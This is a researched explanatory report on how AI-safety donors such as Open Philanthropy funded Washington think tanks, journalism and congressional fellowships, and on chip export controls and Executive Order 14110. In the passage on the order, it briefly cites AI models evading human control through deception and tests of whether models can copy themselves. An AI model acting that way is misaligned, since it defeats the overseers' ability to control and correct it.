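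Her total is believable and may even be low, since Open Philanthropy alone had reached about $850 million by then. But it doesn't support Sacks's conclusion that donors created the distrust. Much of the money went to researchers who study how AI models behave, and most of the public has never heard of them. Sacks would need evidence that people exposed to the groups' campaigns changed their minds.

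### Sam Bankman-Fried's year in Washington

For most of 2022 Bankman-Fried looked like a second major donor on the scale of Moskovitz. As a student he had met William MacAskill, who encouraged him to earn a lot of money so he could give it away, and he later founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund said it would give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million.

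Separately, Bankman-Fried reported roughly $40 million in federal political donations for the 2022 elections, nearly all of it to Democrats and groups that supported them. The best-known candidate he backed was Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy at Oxford and Georgetown and ran for Congress in Oregon. Bankman-Fried funded a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It spent more than $10 million on Flynn's primary, which Flynn lost by about two to one.

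Bankman-Fried's people lobbied mainly for causes other than AI. His brother Gabriel ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which wanted Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on preventing the next pandemic, and Bankman-Fried himself spent a good deal of his time in Washington on cryptocurrency rules. The Flynn campaign also talked much more about pandemics than about AI. So his political money, despite the attention it got, seems to have done little for AI policy.

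FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that much of the money was gone. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days, and grantees wondered whether they would have to return what they had already received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations.

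The collapse left Open Philanthropy with no rival of similar size, just before ChatGPT got policymakers in Washington interested in AI. The collapse also made it awkward to be associated with effective altruism.

### The think tanks and advocacy groups

Open Philanthropy recommended its first large grant in Washington in January 2019, well before ChatGPT's release. The grant was for $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy's public record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but most of CSET's work has been on subjects familiar to defense officials, such as computer chips, skilled immigration and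 China's technology industry.

Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* records another $8 million in January 2021 and describes CSET as a think tank that Open Philanthropy's support had "incubated". According to CSET, a third grant, of $42 million, took its total funding past $100 million and was meant to last through 2025. Other foundations also contribute, but much less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* shows a gift of $275,000 in October 2024, about a quarter of one percent of what Open Philanthropy had given.

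Matheny left for the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation the next year. *Politico* reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, mostly for work on AI and other emerging technologies. RAND dates from the 1940s and receives several hundred million dollars a year, largely from government contracts, so the money was unlikely to give Open Philanthropy control of the institution, but it could greatly expand a small part of it. *Politico* described Matheny as a well-known effective altruist, which makes him the clearest case of someone from the movement running an institution that isn't part of it.

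Former defense officials founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also an established think tank, in 2007. Open Philanthropy gave it a little under $5 million for AI governance work in 2022. CNAS also takes money from defense contractors, technology companies and governments. Calling it an EA organization would be misleading, although Matsakis reports, citing an unnamed source, that IAPS had been coordinating with it.

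The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction, depended much more on this group of donors. Open Philanthropy gave it roughly $10 million in 2022 and 2023, and FTX gave it $6.5 million, which FTX's bankruptcy managers later investigated. The center registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, credits 80,000 Hours with steering him into AI safety but says he isn't an advocate of effective altruism.

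The founders of two other groups had clearer roots in the movement than their funding would suggest:

- **The AI Policy Institute (AIPI).** Daniel Colson, a 30-year-old entrepreneur, launched it in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. It commissioned polls on AI, which *Axios* and *Vox* covered, and within about two months said that it had met with two dozen lawmakers. Colson had earlier helped to run a project that aimed to start an EA group at every college. By 2023, according to Matsakis, he was trying to distance himself from the movement.
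- **Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).** Eric Gastfriend, who ran an addiction-treatment startup with his father, told Matsakis in 2023 that he was paying for the whole project himself. He had co-founded Harvard's EA student group. ARI launched publicly in March 2024 with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Pentagon official, as its president. It describes itself as nonpartisan and independent of the technology industry.

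IAPS had both an EA funder and an EA parent organization, so there is less to argue about in its case.

Matsakis thinks that IAPS and AIPI belong to "the same broad ideological tradition", whatever their founders call themselves, because both are mainly concerned with AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on Earth. That seems a fair description of those two and of the Center for AI Safety. It fits CSET and CNAS badly, because a researcher at either can spend years on export controls for chips without having a view on whether AI will kill everyone.

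The grant records show that Open Philanthropy chose which people and subjects would get more money. This gave it real influence, because officials who need advice quickly on a new issue turn to whoever already has staff working on it, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy had been paying for such staff for four years. But the records don't show Open Philanthropy telling researchers what to conclude, and the money did not go only to people with links to the movement. Longterm Wiki's *SeedAI — General Support*, a copy of a March 2025 grant record, shows $1.6 million for SeedAI, a policy group that works on testing AI systems and on technologies that reduce risk.

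### Did the money avoid the right?

Moskovitz and Tuna are Democratic donors, and some people in the EA and rationalist communities thought their politics were limiting the work on AI. In late 2024, critics complained that Good Ventures wouldn't fund policy work even slightly right of center.

The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team called this an exaggeration, but conceded that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He pointed out that it did fund groups that work with Republicans, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices. His team also sent right-leaning proposals to other donors. He thought that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that good proposals were scarce.

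His critics answered that Open Philanthropy had partly caused the shortage. Few people will leave a job to start a conservative AI group if they suspect that the field's dominant funder will turn them down, and the other donors rejected many of the proposals they received. One critic estimated that about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. The team's head denied that this was true of AI policy.

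Both sides agreed that the largest funder wouldn't support some conservative work, but disagreed about how much that mattered. It probably mattered more after January 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress and the AI-risk groups needed Republican allies.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, claims that EA's biggest donors and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It puts their political donations at more than $611 million, with 99.8% going to Democrats. It attributes $135 million of that to Moskovitz, with none going to Republicans.

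The claim about Moskovitz is broadly right. In 2016 he and Tuna pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, and federal filings show large gifts to Democratic groups in later elections. The combined totals are much less useful because most of the $43 billion has been promised but not yet given. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient, which has spent heavily on health programs in poor countries.

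Moskovitz also accounts for less than a quarter of the $611 million. The Bull Moose Project's count also includes donors such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Both were major Democratic donors for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI and has written a book arguing for optimism about AI.

The 99.8% figure is also hard to reconcile with the donations of Bankman-Fried, whom the Bull Moose Project includes. After FTX failed, he said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had hidden the Republican part. His deputy Ryan Salame reported about $24 million in donations to Republicans in his own name, and later pleaded guilty to making illegal contributions with FTX's money. If 99.8% of $611 million went to Democrats, only about $1.2 million can have gone to anyone else, which is about a twentieth of Salame's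 donations alone.

The *New York Post* then described the $611 million as donations to candidates, "dark money groups and so-called AI safety organizations", although the Bull Moose Project's summary calls all of it political giving. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account "deceptive even for them".

### A new name

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it said it wanted a name for an organization with many donors. According to Longterm Wiki, "Co" was meant to suggest collaboration and "efficient" its interest in cost-effectiveness. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. That was about a fifth of the total, which passed $1 billion.

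Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, writes that press coverage had bothered Open Philanthropy, especially a series of critical stories in *Politico*, and that it hired more people with experience in political communications in the months around its name change.

Both accounts could be true. Outside money has grown, and an organization seeking new donors has an obvious reason to want a fresh start with the press. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage", though he still agrees with the movement's goal and Coefficient still funds much of its infrastructure. But the old name never mentioned effective altruism, so changing it was a poor way to hide the connection, and critics began writing "formerly Open Philanthropy".

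### Paying for journalists

Some of the same donors also fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022 and pays early-career journalists to spend several months covering AI at established news organizations. *Time*, Bloomberg, *The Verge*, the *Los Angeles Times* and NBC News have taken its fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy as the largest donor. FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

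In the fall of 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized it, including FLI. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete control over what they write and that Tarbell never directs coverage. He thought it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporter's funding instead of the findings. People at several host newsrooms also told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows.

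OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers of its story about threats against FLI that FLI helps pay the reporter's salary. The omission doesn't make the story wrong, and OpenAI declined to comment on the story when Tani asked.

The *Examiner* argues more broadly that the fellowship slants the news. Its reporters reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation came up often. But they also list topics such as deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots, eating disorders and the electricity that data centers use. Those are mostly the concerns of the present-harms camp, and many reporters without a Tarbell salary write about them too. The *Examiner* didn't compare the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat, which would have been a better test.

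The stronger argument is that Tarbell's funding affects which journalism jobs survive. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Even if Tarbell never influences a sentence of coverage, its donors have made reporting on AI cheaper for a newsroom than reporting on other subjects. Tani thinks the fellows have produced real scoops, but he still suggests that editors should be wary of taking journalists whose outside funder has a point of view. His own employer, *Semafor*, had a Tarbell fellow for a few weeks and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

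Tarbell hasn't shrunk in response to the criticism. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell will give $10 million to newsrooms and other AI reporting projects by the end of 2027.

### How the sums compare

AI companies and their critics who focus on present harms also spend money on AI policy, but their spending is hard to compare with Coefficient's grants.

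| Who | What the money pays for | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (2025) | AI safety research, security, and recruiting and training people | $351 million |
| Ten foundations in the Humanity AI coalition (pledged in 2025) | AI's effects on democracy, work, education and culture | $100 million |
| Meta (2024) | Federal lobbying on all subjects | $24 million |
| CSET (average for 2019–2025) | One think tank | $15 million |
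| OpenAI (2024) | Federal lobbying on all subjects | $1.8 million |

Lobbying disclosures are a poor basis for the claim, often made by critics of effective altruism, that AI safety donors outspend everybody, even though these figures seem to support it. The disclosures mainly cover paying people to contact officials about particular decisions. They leave out advertising, most of what companies give to think tanks, and election spending, which can be very large. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. (Hashim and Irwin's newsletter, *Transformer*, is a Tarbell project.) Most of Coefficient's total goes to research that has no lobbying counterpart.

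CSET, a fairer comparison, received about $15 million a year over seven years, roughly three-fifths of what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2024. So Open Philanthropy never spent more than the technology industry as a whole to influence Washington. But in 2019 few other donors were paying for full-time experts on AI and national security, so $55 million made a large difference.

The catastrophic-risk camp has had more money than the present-harms camp. When Timnit Gebru, whose research had exposed errors in face-analysis software, founded her own institute in December 2021, the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others gave it $3.7 million. CSET had started with fifteen times as much. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 the Humanity AI coalition, which includes several of the same foundations, pledged $500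 million over five years. The coalition's five-year pledge is about half of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 alone, and it is spread over subjects as varied as schools and the arts.

The difference could soon become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith cites an estimate, made before Anthropic went public, that stock offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger thinks this could mean about $40 billion in giving a year, though not all of it would go to AI. Much of that wealth would disappear if AI companies lost most of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, in which case the old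 and new donors would have less to give at the same time.

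## How did privately funded fellows come to work on AI in government?

Since 2022, donors who worry about AI have also paid for specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many of these fellows come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began as an Open Philanthropy project. Outside groups had been lending scientists to Congress since the 1970s, but critics objected that one couple supplied most of Horizon's early money just as Congress was deciding how to regulate AI.

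### Why offices wanted them

House offices had 3,040 fewer staff in 2015 than in 1979, according to Brookings Institution figures in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In 1995 Congress also stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members technical advice. Congressional offices have fixed budgets, and few can afford to hire an AI specialist, but a privately funded fellow costs them nothing.

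Federal agencies have more money but also struggle to recruit. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said he thought culture mattered more than pay, because AI engineers and government hiring managers come from different worlds and often never find each other. He had seen this in 2019 while helping hire staff for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. People who understood the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky hires. It was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI.

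Zwetsloot said the government needs permanent expertise of its own and that fellowship programs are too small to supply it by themselves.

### From application to desk

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice to students, describes how Horizon chooses and places its newest cohort, which starts work in 2027. Applicants answer written questions, sit for interviews, provide references, and do a short paid work test. They need to know a lot about AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, but don't need policy experience. Applications closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

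From January to March the fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

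Fellows usually start full-time work in the summer and stay for a year, with the possibility of a second. Junior fellows work for six months and only at think tanks. Horizon pays $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, a new level for people with about 12 years' experience or more. It adds $17,000 in place of benefits. Horizon has also started a "rapid response" fellowship to place people with policy experience in executive-branch offices as quickly as possible.

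The host supervises the fellow and decides what the fellow works on, which may have little to do with catastrophe. Zwetsloot said that one early fellow helped run the government's free Covid test program, and that others worked on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity.

According to Binghamton University, more than 90% of Horizon alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Most of Horizon's long-run influence probably comes from these jobs, because a donor who pays for one year may start a career that taxpayers then fund for decades. The percentage doesn't show how many of these people would have gone into government anyway. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge recommends Horizon and reports that all the fellows it interviewed felt the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Their answers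 may be biased, since people tend to speak well of a program that has just found them a job.

### Who pays Horizon

Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding, and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization, so the 2023 gift would have covered more than four years at that rate.

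Horizon says it has many donors from across the ideological spectrum. Public records don't show how much it still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors hand over money and later recommend where it should go. The filings name the manager but not the donor, so the money could have come from new supporters or from earlier ones giving through these funds.

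The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus placements at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation have also taken fellows. The higher number in Republican offices is a little surprising, given the complaints that Good Ventures wouldn't pay for work on the right.

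### Agencies and Congress have different rules

Press accounts tend to give a single legal basis for all these placements. The Examiner and Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 and say it covers Congress as well as the agencies, which appears to be a mistake.

The Act, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, allows employees of certain nonprofits to work at a "Federal agency" for up to two years, which the head of the agency can extend by two more. To qualify, a nonprofit must have as one of its main functions offering services such as research, education or professional advice to governments or universities. The definition of "Federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and several bodies that serve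 Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but it doesn't list House or Senate offices. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not very similar to the bodies listed.

Congress admits fellows under exceptions to its ethics rules. In 1977 a House commission concluded that private companies and other outsiders shouldn't pay for the House's official business. The House then banned "unofficial office accounts", and its ethics committee decided that free labor was as bad as free money. But the committee made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage.

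A Horizon fellow in Congress is officially there to learn, though the office probably wants the fellow's existing expertise. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bars offices from giving fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The manual gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help as long as she doesn't work on legislation that directly benefits the company.

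The Senate has a similar exception but with a broader restriction. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, fellows who get their money mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests.

Whether this rule restricts Horizon fellows depends on who counts as the funder and what counts as an interest. Horizon takes no policy positions, so there is hardly any conflict if it is the funder. But if the funder is Moskovitz, and an interest can be a cause as well as a business, a literal reading would have kept the early fellows away from AI altogether. The same reading would keep a cancer charity's fellow away from cancer research, which would defeat much of the purpose of having fellows. The rule works best for companies that want contracts or lighter regulation, and poorly for donors who want to advance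 a cause.

The 1970 Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Congress designed it mainly for exchanges with state and local governments, for "work of mutual concern" that benefits both sides. Federal conflict-of-interest law still applies to people on these assignments, but it mostly deals with financial interests.

Disclosure is also uneven. A senator who hosts a fellow paid by an outside sponsor must report the sponsor and the pay when the work starts, every quarter and when it ends, but the House has no such requirement. POGO compared the Senate's forms with a directory of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and found that only 30% of those who served between 2008 and 2018 had submitted both required forms. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), the form for reporting pay, has a space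 for the sponsoring organization but none for its donors, so a senator could complete it correctly for a Horizon fellow without mentioning Moskovitz.

### The row of October 2023

These fellows came to wide attention in October 2023, when *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. According to Lazzaro's summary of the report, each of those three senators had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licenses for AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

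Tim Stretton, who runs POGO's work on congressional oversight, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to potentially write AI laws. He called this a conflict of interest. His concern about the rules was reasonable, and POGO has safeguards for its own congressional fellows. They agree in writing not to work on anything that benefits POGO, and it limits its conversations with them to matters such as pay.

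Horizon's main funder, Open Philanthropy, doesn't sell AI, so "industry" was the wrong word for it, but it did have ties to companies that do, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017. Asked about fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

Lazzaro also called the influence covert, which is an overstatement, because Open Philanthropy had published the early fellows' names, backgrounds and hosts on its website. Still, a voter who called a senator's office would have had no easy way to learn who paid the person advising on AI.

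Horizon replied that hosts direct the fellows' work, that it does not screen applicants for ideology, and that it turns away donors who want to influence specific policies. None of its critics has produced an example of a donor instructing a fellow. But a funder can have influence without giving instructions, by deciding what kind of expert to pay for. In its original announcement of the program, Open Philanthropy sought people interested in or knowledgeable about the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. Effective altruists also advertise the fellowship to each other. The movement's website has a listing titled *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks".

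Horizon could therefore be telling the truth about screening and still end up with far more effective altruists than a random group of AI engineers would, though it is unclear how many more. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

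On the movement's discussion forum, several people complained that *Politico* had held critics to a lower standard than defenders and had treated fears about AI as silly without examining the arguments for them. But one commenter thought it entirely reasonable to raise Open Philanthropy's personal and financial ties to AI companies, though they guessed that Horizon would look fairly ordinary compared with what other industries do in Washington. Another argued that effective altruists had written mainly for people who already agreed with them and could hardly blame journalists for being unconvinced.

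### TechCongress and the AAAS

Other fellowships lend some support to the guess that Horizon is fairly ordinary. TechCongress, which a former House staffer founded to bring technologists to Capitol Hill, has placed 123 fellows in congressional offices over ten years, according to its *Meet the Fellows*. That is about eight times as many congressional placements as the Examiner counted for Horizon. Its *Where They're Serving* describes a 2026 cohort of 15, whose subjects include AI, data privacy and export controls. The Knight Foundation, one of TechCongress' backers, gave it $2.5 million in 2022.

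The AAAS has helped place scientists in Congress since 1973, and it now has a group of fellows who specialize in AI. Wood (2025) reports that it chose six from more than 230 candidates for congressional posts from September 2025 to August 2026. In December 2023, *Politico* reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping pay for AI fellows in Congress through the AAAS.

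Those company-backed fellows seem harder to defend than Horizon's under the Senate's rule, unless the companies' share was too small to count as the main funding. The rule specifically covers money from an industry, and the companies stood to gain or lose from the bills. Stretton's complaint about the AI industry also fits the company-backed fellows better than Horizon's.

### Did a fellow shape the GAIN AI Act?

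Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced AI chips. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. The Washington Examiner suggests that a Horizon fellow may have contributed to the GAIN AI Act.

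The newspaper established that Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and that during the fellowship his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. It also noted that many effective altruists favor restrictions on selling chips to China. Banks's office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. It is a plausible inference that the fellow worked on the bill, since an office with a technology specialist would probably ask that person about a technology bill. There is much less evidence for the further inference that the fellow changed it.

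The Examiner has better evidence about two other fellows because it comes from Horizon's own profiles of them. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and studied how they might reduce risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists care about, but don't establish that their work changed the policy.

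POGO reported an older case with stronger evidence. In April 2016, Senator Lisa Murkowski publicly thanked several staff members by name for their work on a large energy bill, including Benjamin Reinke, a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society. He had already written on the society's blog that he was working on the bill and its amendments. The society had lobbied on a nuclear energy proposal that became part of the bill. But POGO couldn't tell which sections Reinke had worked on, and it didn't accuse the society of using him to manipulate the legislation.

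For the GAIN AI Act, the easiest evidence to check would be the Senate's public form, which should list who paid the fellow and when. Drafts, emails or a colleague's account could show whether the fellow wrote or changed any of the text. It would be hardest to show that Banks would otherwise have introduced a different bill, or none. He was a China hawk long before he hosted the fellow, and Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of AI chips, supported the bill too. Giving American companies first claim on the chips is also at least as consistent with wanting to beat China as with fearing AI, since it would help American developers build more powerful models.

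## What did the movement change in White House and agency policy?

Executive-branch officials left better records than Senator Banks's office did. Between 2022 and 2024, they turned three ideas popular with the catastrophic-risk camp into policy: keeping the best chips from China, making companies report their largest training runs, and testing models before release. People with ties to Open Philanthropy worked on all three. But officials also had other reasons to act, and there is usually better evidence that the movement shaped a policy's details than that it caused the policy to exist.

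### Chips for China

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licenses to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Data exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for training AI, exceeded both limits. The bureau also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping some Chinese chip factories.

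Nvidia soon offered China the A800, an A100 with its data link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the bureau removed data-link speed from its criteria, which brought the A800 under the controls too.

Several of the officials involved came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy launched. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, held senior White House technology posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. *Semafor* called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council,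 and Saif Khan, who joined the council's staff, also came from CSET.

Khan had done some of the research behind the idea. In a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, he and Carrick Flynn, the effective altruist who later ran for Congress in Oregon, proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling China the machines it needs to make advanced chips. They would have let China keep buying the chips, partly because its dependence on them would give democracies leverage. The Biden administration restricted both, going well beyond their proposal on chips.

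Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the 2022 controls looked as if CSET had "carefully directed" them. The evidence is that people from CSET had long written in favor of using export rules to slow China's progress in AI, and then held jobs where they could do it. That makes influence likely, but it doesn't show that the think tank directed anyone, and Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

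Washington also had many reasons unrelated to effective altruism for restricting chips. The first Trump administration cut China's Huawei off from chips made with American technology and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended controls on such machines to keep China at least two generations behind. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". The bureau justified the rules by citing Chinese weapons programs and surveillance.

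Effective altruism and hawkishness on China are hard to separate as motives, even within one person. Matheny, whom *Politico* called an effective altruist, was also a former intelligence official who had served on the national security commission. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence*, was consistent with either motive. Matheny (2023) said he was especially worried about AI helping to create cyberweapons and bioweapons that nobody could defend against. He thought the most likely route was an adversary using models stolen from the United States, or ones built with American chips.

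Washington would probably have restricted chips in some form without the movement, but CSET's people may have had more influence on the form the restrictions took. The Huawei restrictions targeted one company, while the 2022 rules covered all of China and defined the forbidden chips by performance. Writing that definition required people who knew how developers train AI models, and CSET had them on staff.

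### The reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its best-known provision applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example is a version of the loss-of-control argument.

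Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs they were conducting or planning, who held the trained model's parameters, and how they protected those parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of tests in which people tried to get dangerous behavior out of a model, including any tests of whether it could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

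The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Republican critics thought it a stretch to apply the act to chatbots. But the Commerce Department had long used it to survey companies about their production, and a demand for information is more like those surveys than like an order to build tanks. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

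### What 10^26 operations means

Nobody can tell before training how dangerous a model will be, so the order based the duty on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

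A common rule of thumb for the training computation of a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23

That is about one three-hundredth of the threshold. OpenAI didn't publish the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released nine months after the order, used 3.8 × 10^25. So the order set the threshold just above the models of 2023, and it was meant to cover the next generation.

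The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real training runs get less than half of the maximum speed, so about a month is more realistic. At the precision developers normally used then, such a cluster would have needed about 100,000 H100s, and nobody had one that big in 2023.

The threshold is much easier to reach in 2026. A company training a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would pass it in about two weeks and reach seven times the threshold after 100 days, assuming each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, used about five times the threshold. If the order were still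 in force, it would probably cover every leading American developer.

The threshold would also miss some strong models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was competitive with the best American chatbots of late 2024, with about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Policymakers liked using computation because it is easy to measure in advance, but developers keep learning to build capable models with less of it. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing some efficient ones that are just as capable.

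### The rest of the order

Most of the order dealt with other subjects, and the present-harms camp gained a lot from it. Biden told the Labor Department to write principles for employers on job losses, surveillance and pay, and to make clear that employers must pay workers for all their hours even when software tracks them. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole, prisons and predictive policing. Other sections dealt with biased tenant screening, hiring by federal contractors, and whether people denied benefits by an algorithm could appeal to a human. The White House budget office had to examine agencies' purchases of personal data from brokers.

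The budget office also had to set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The order took some of these directly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

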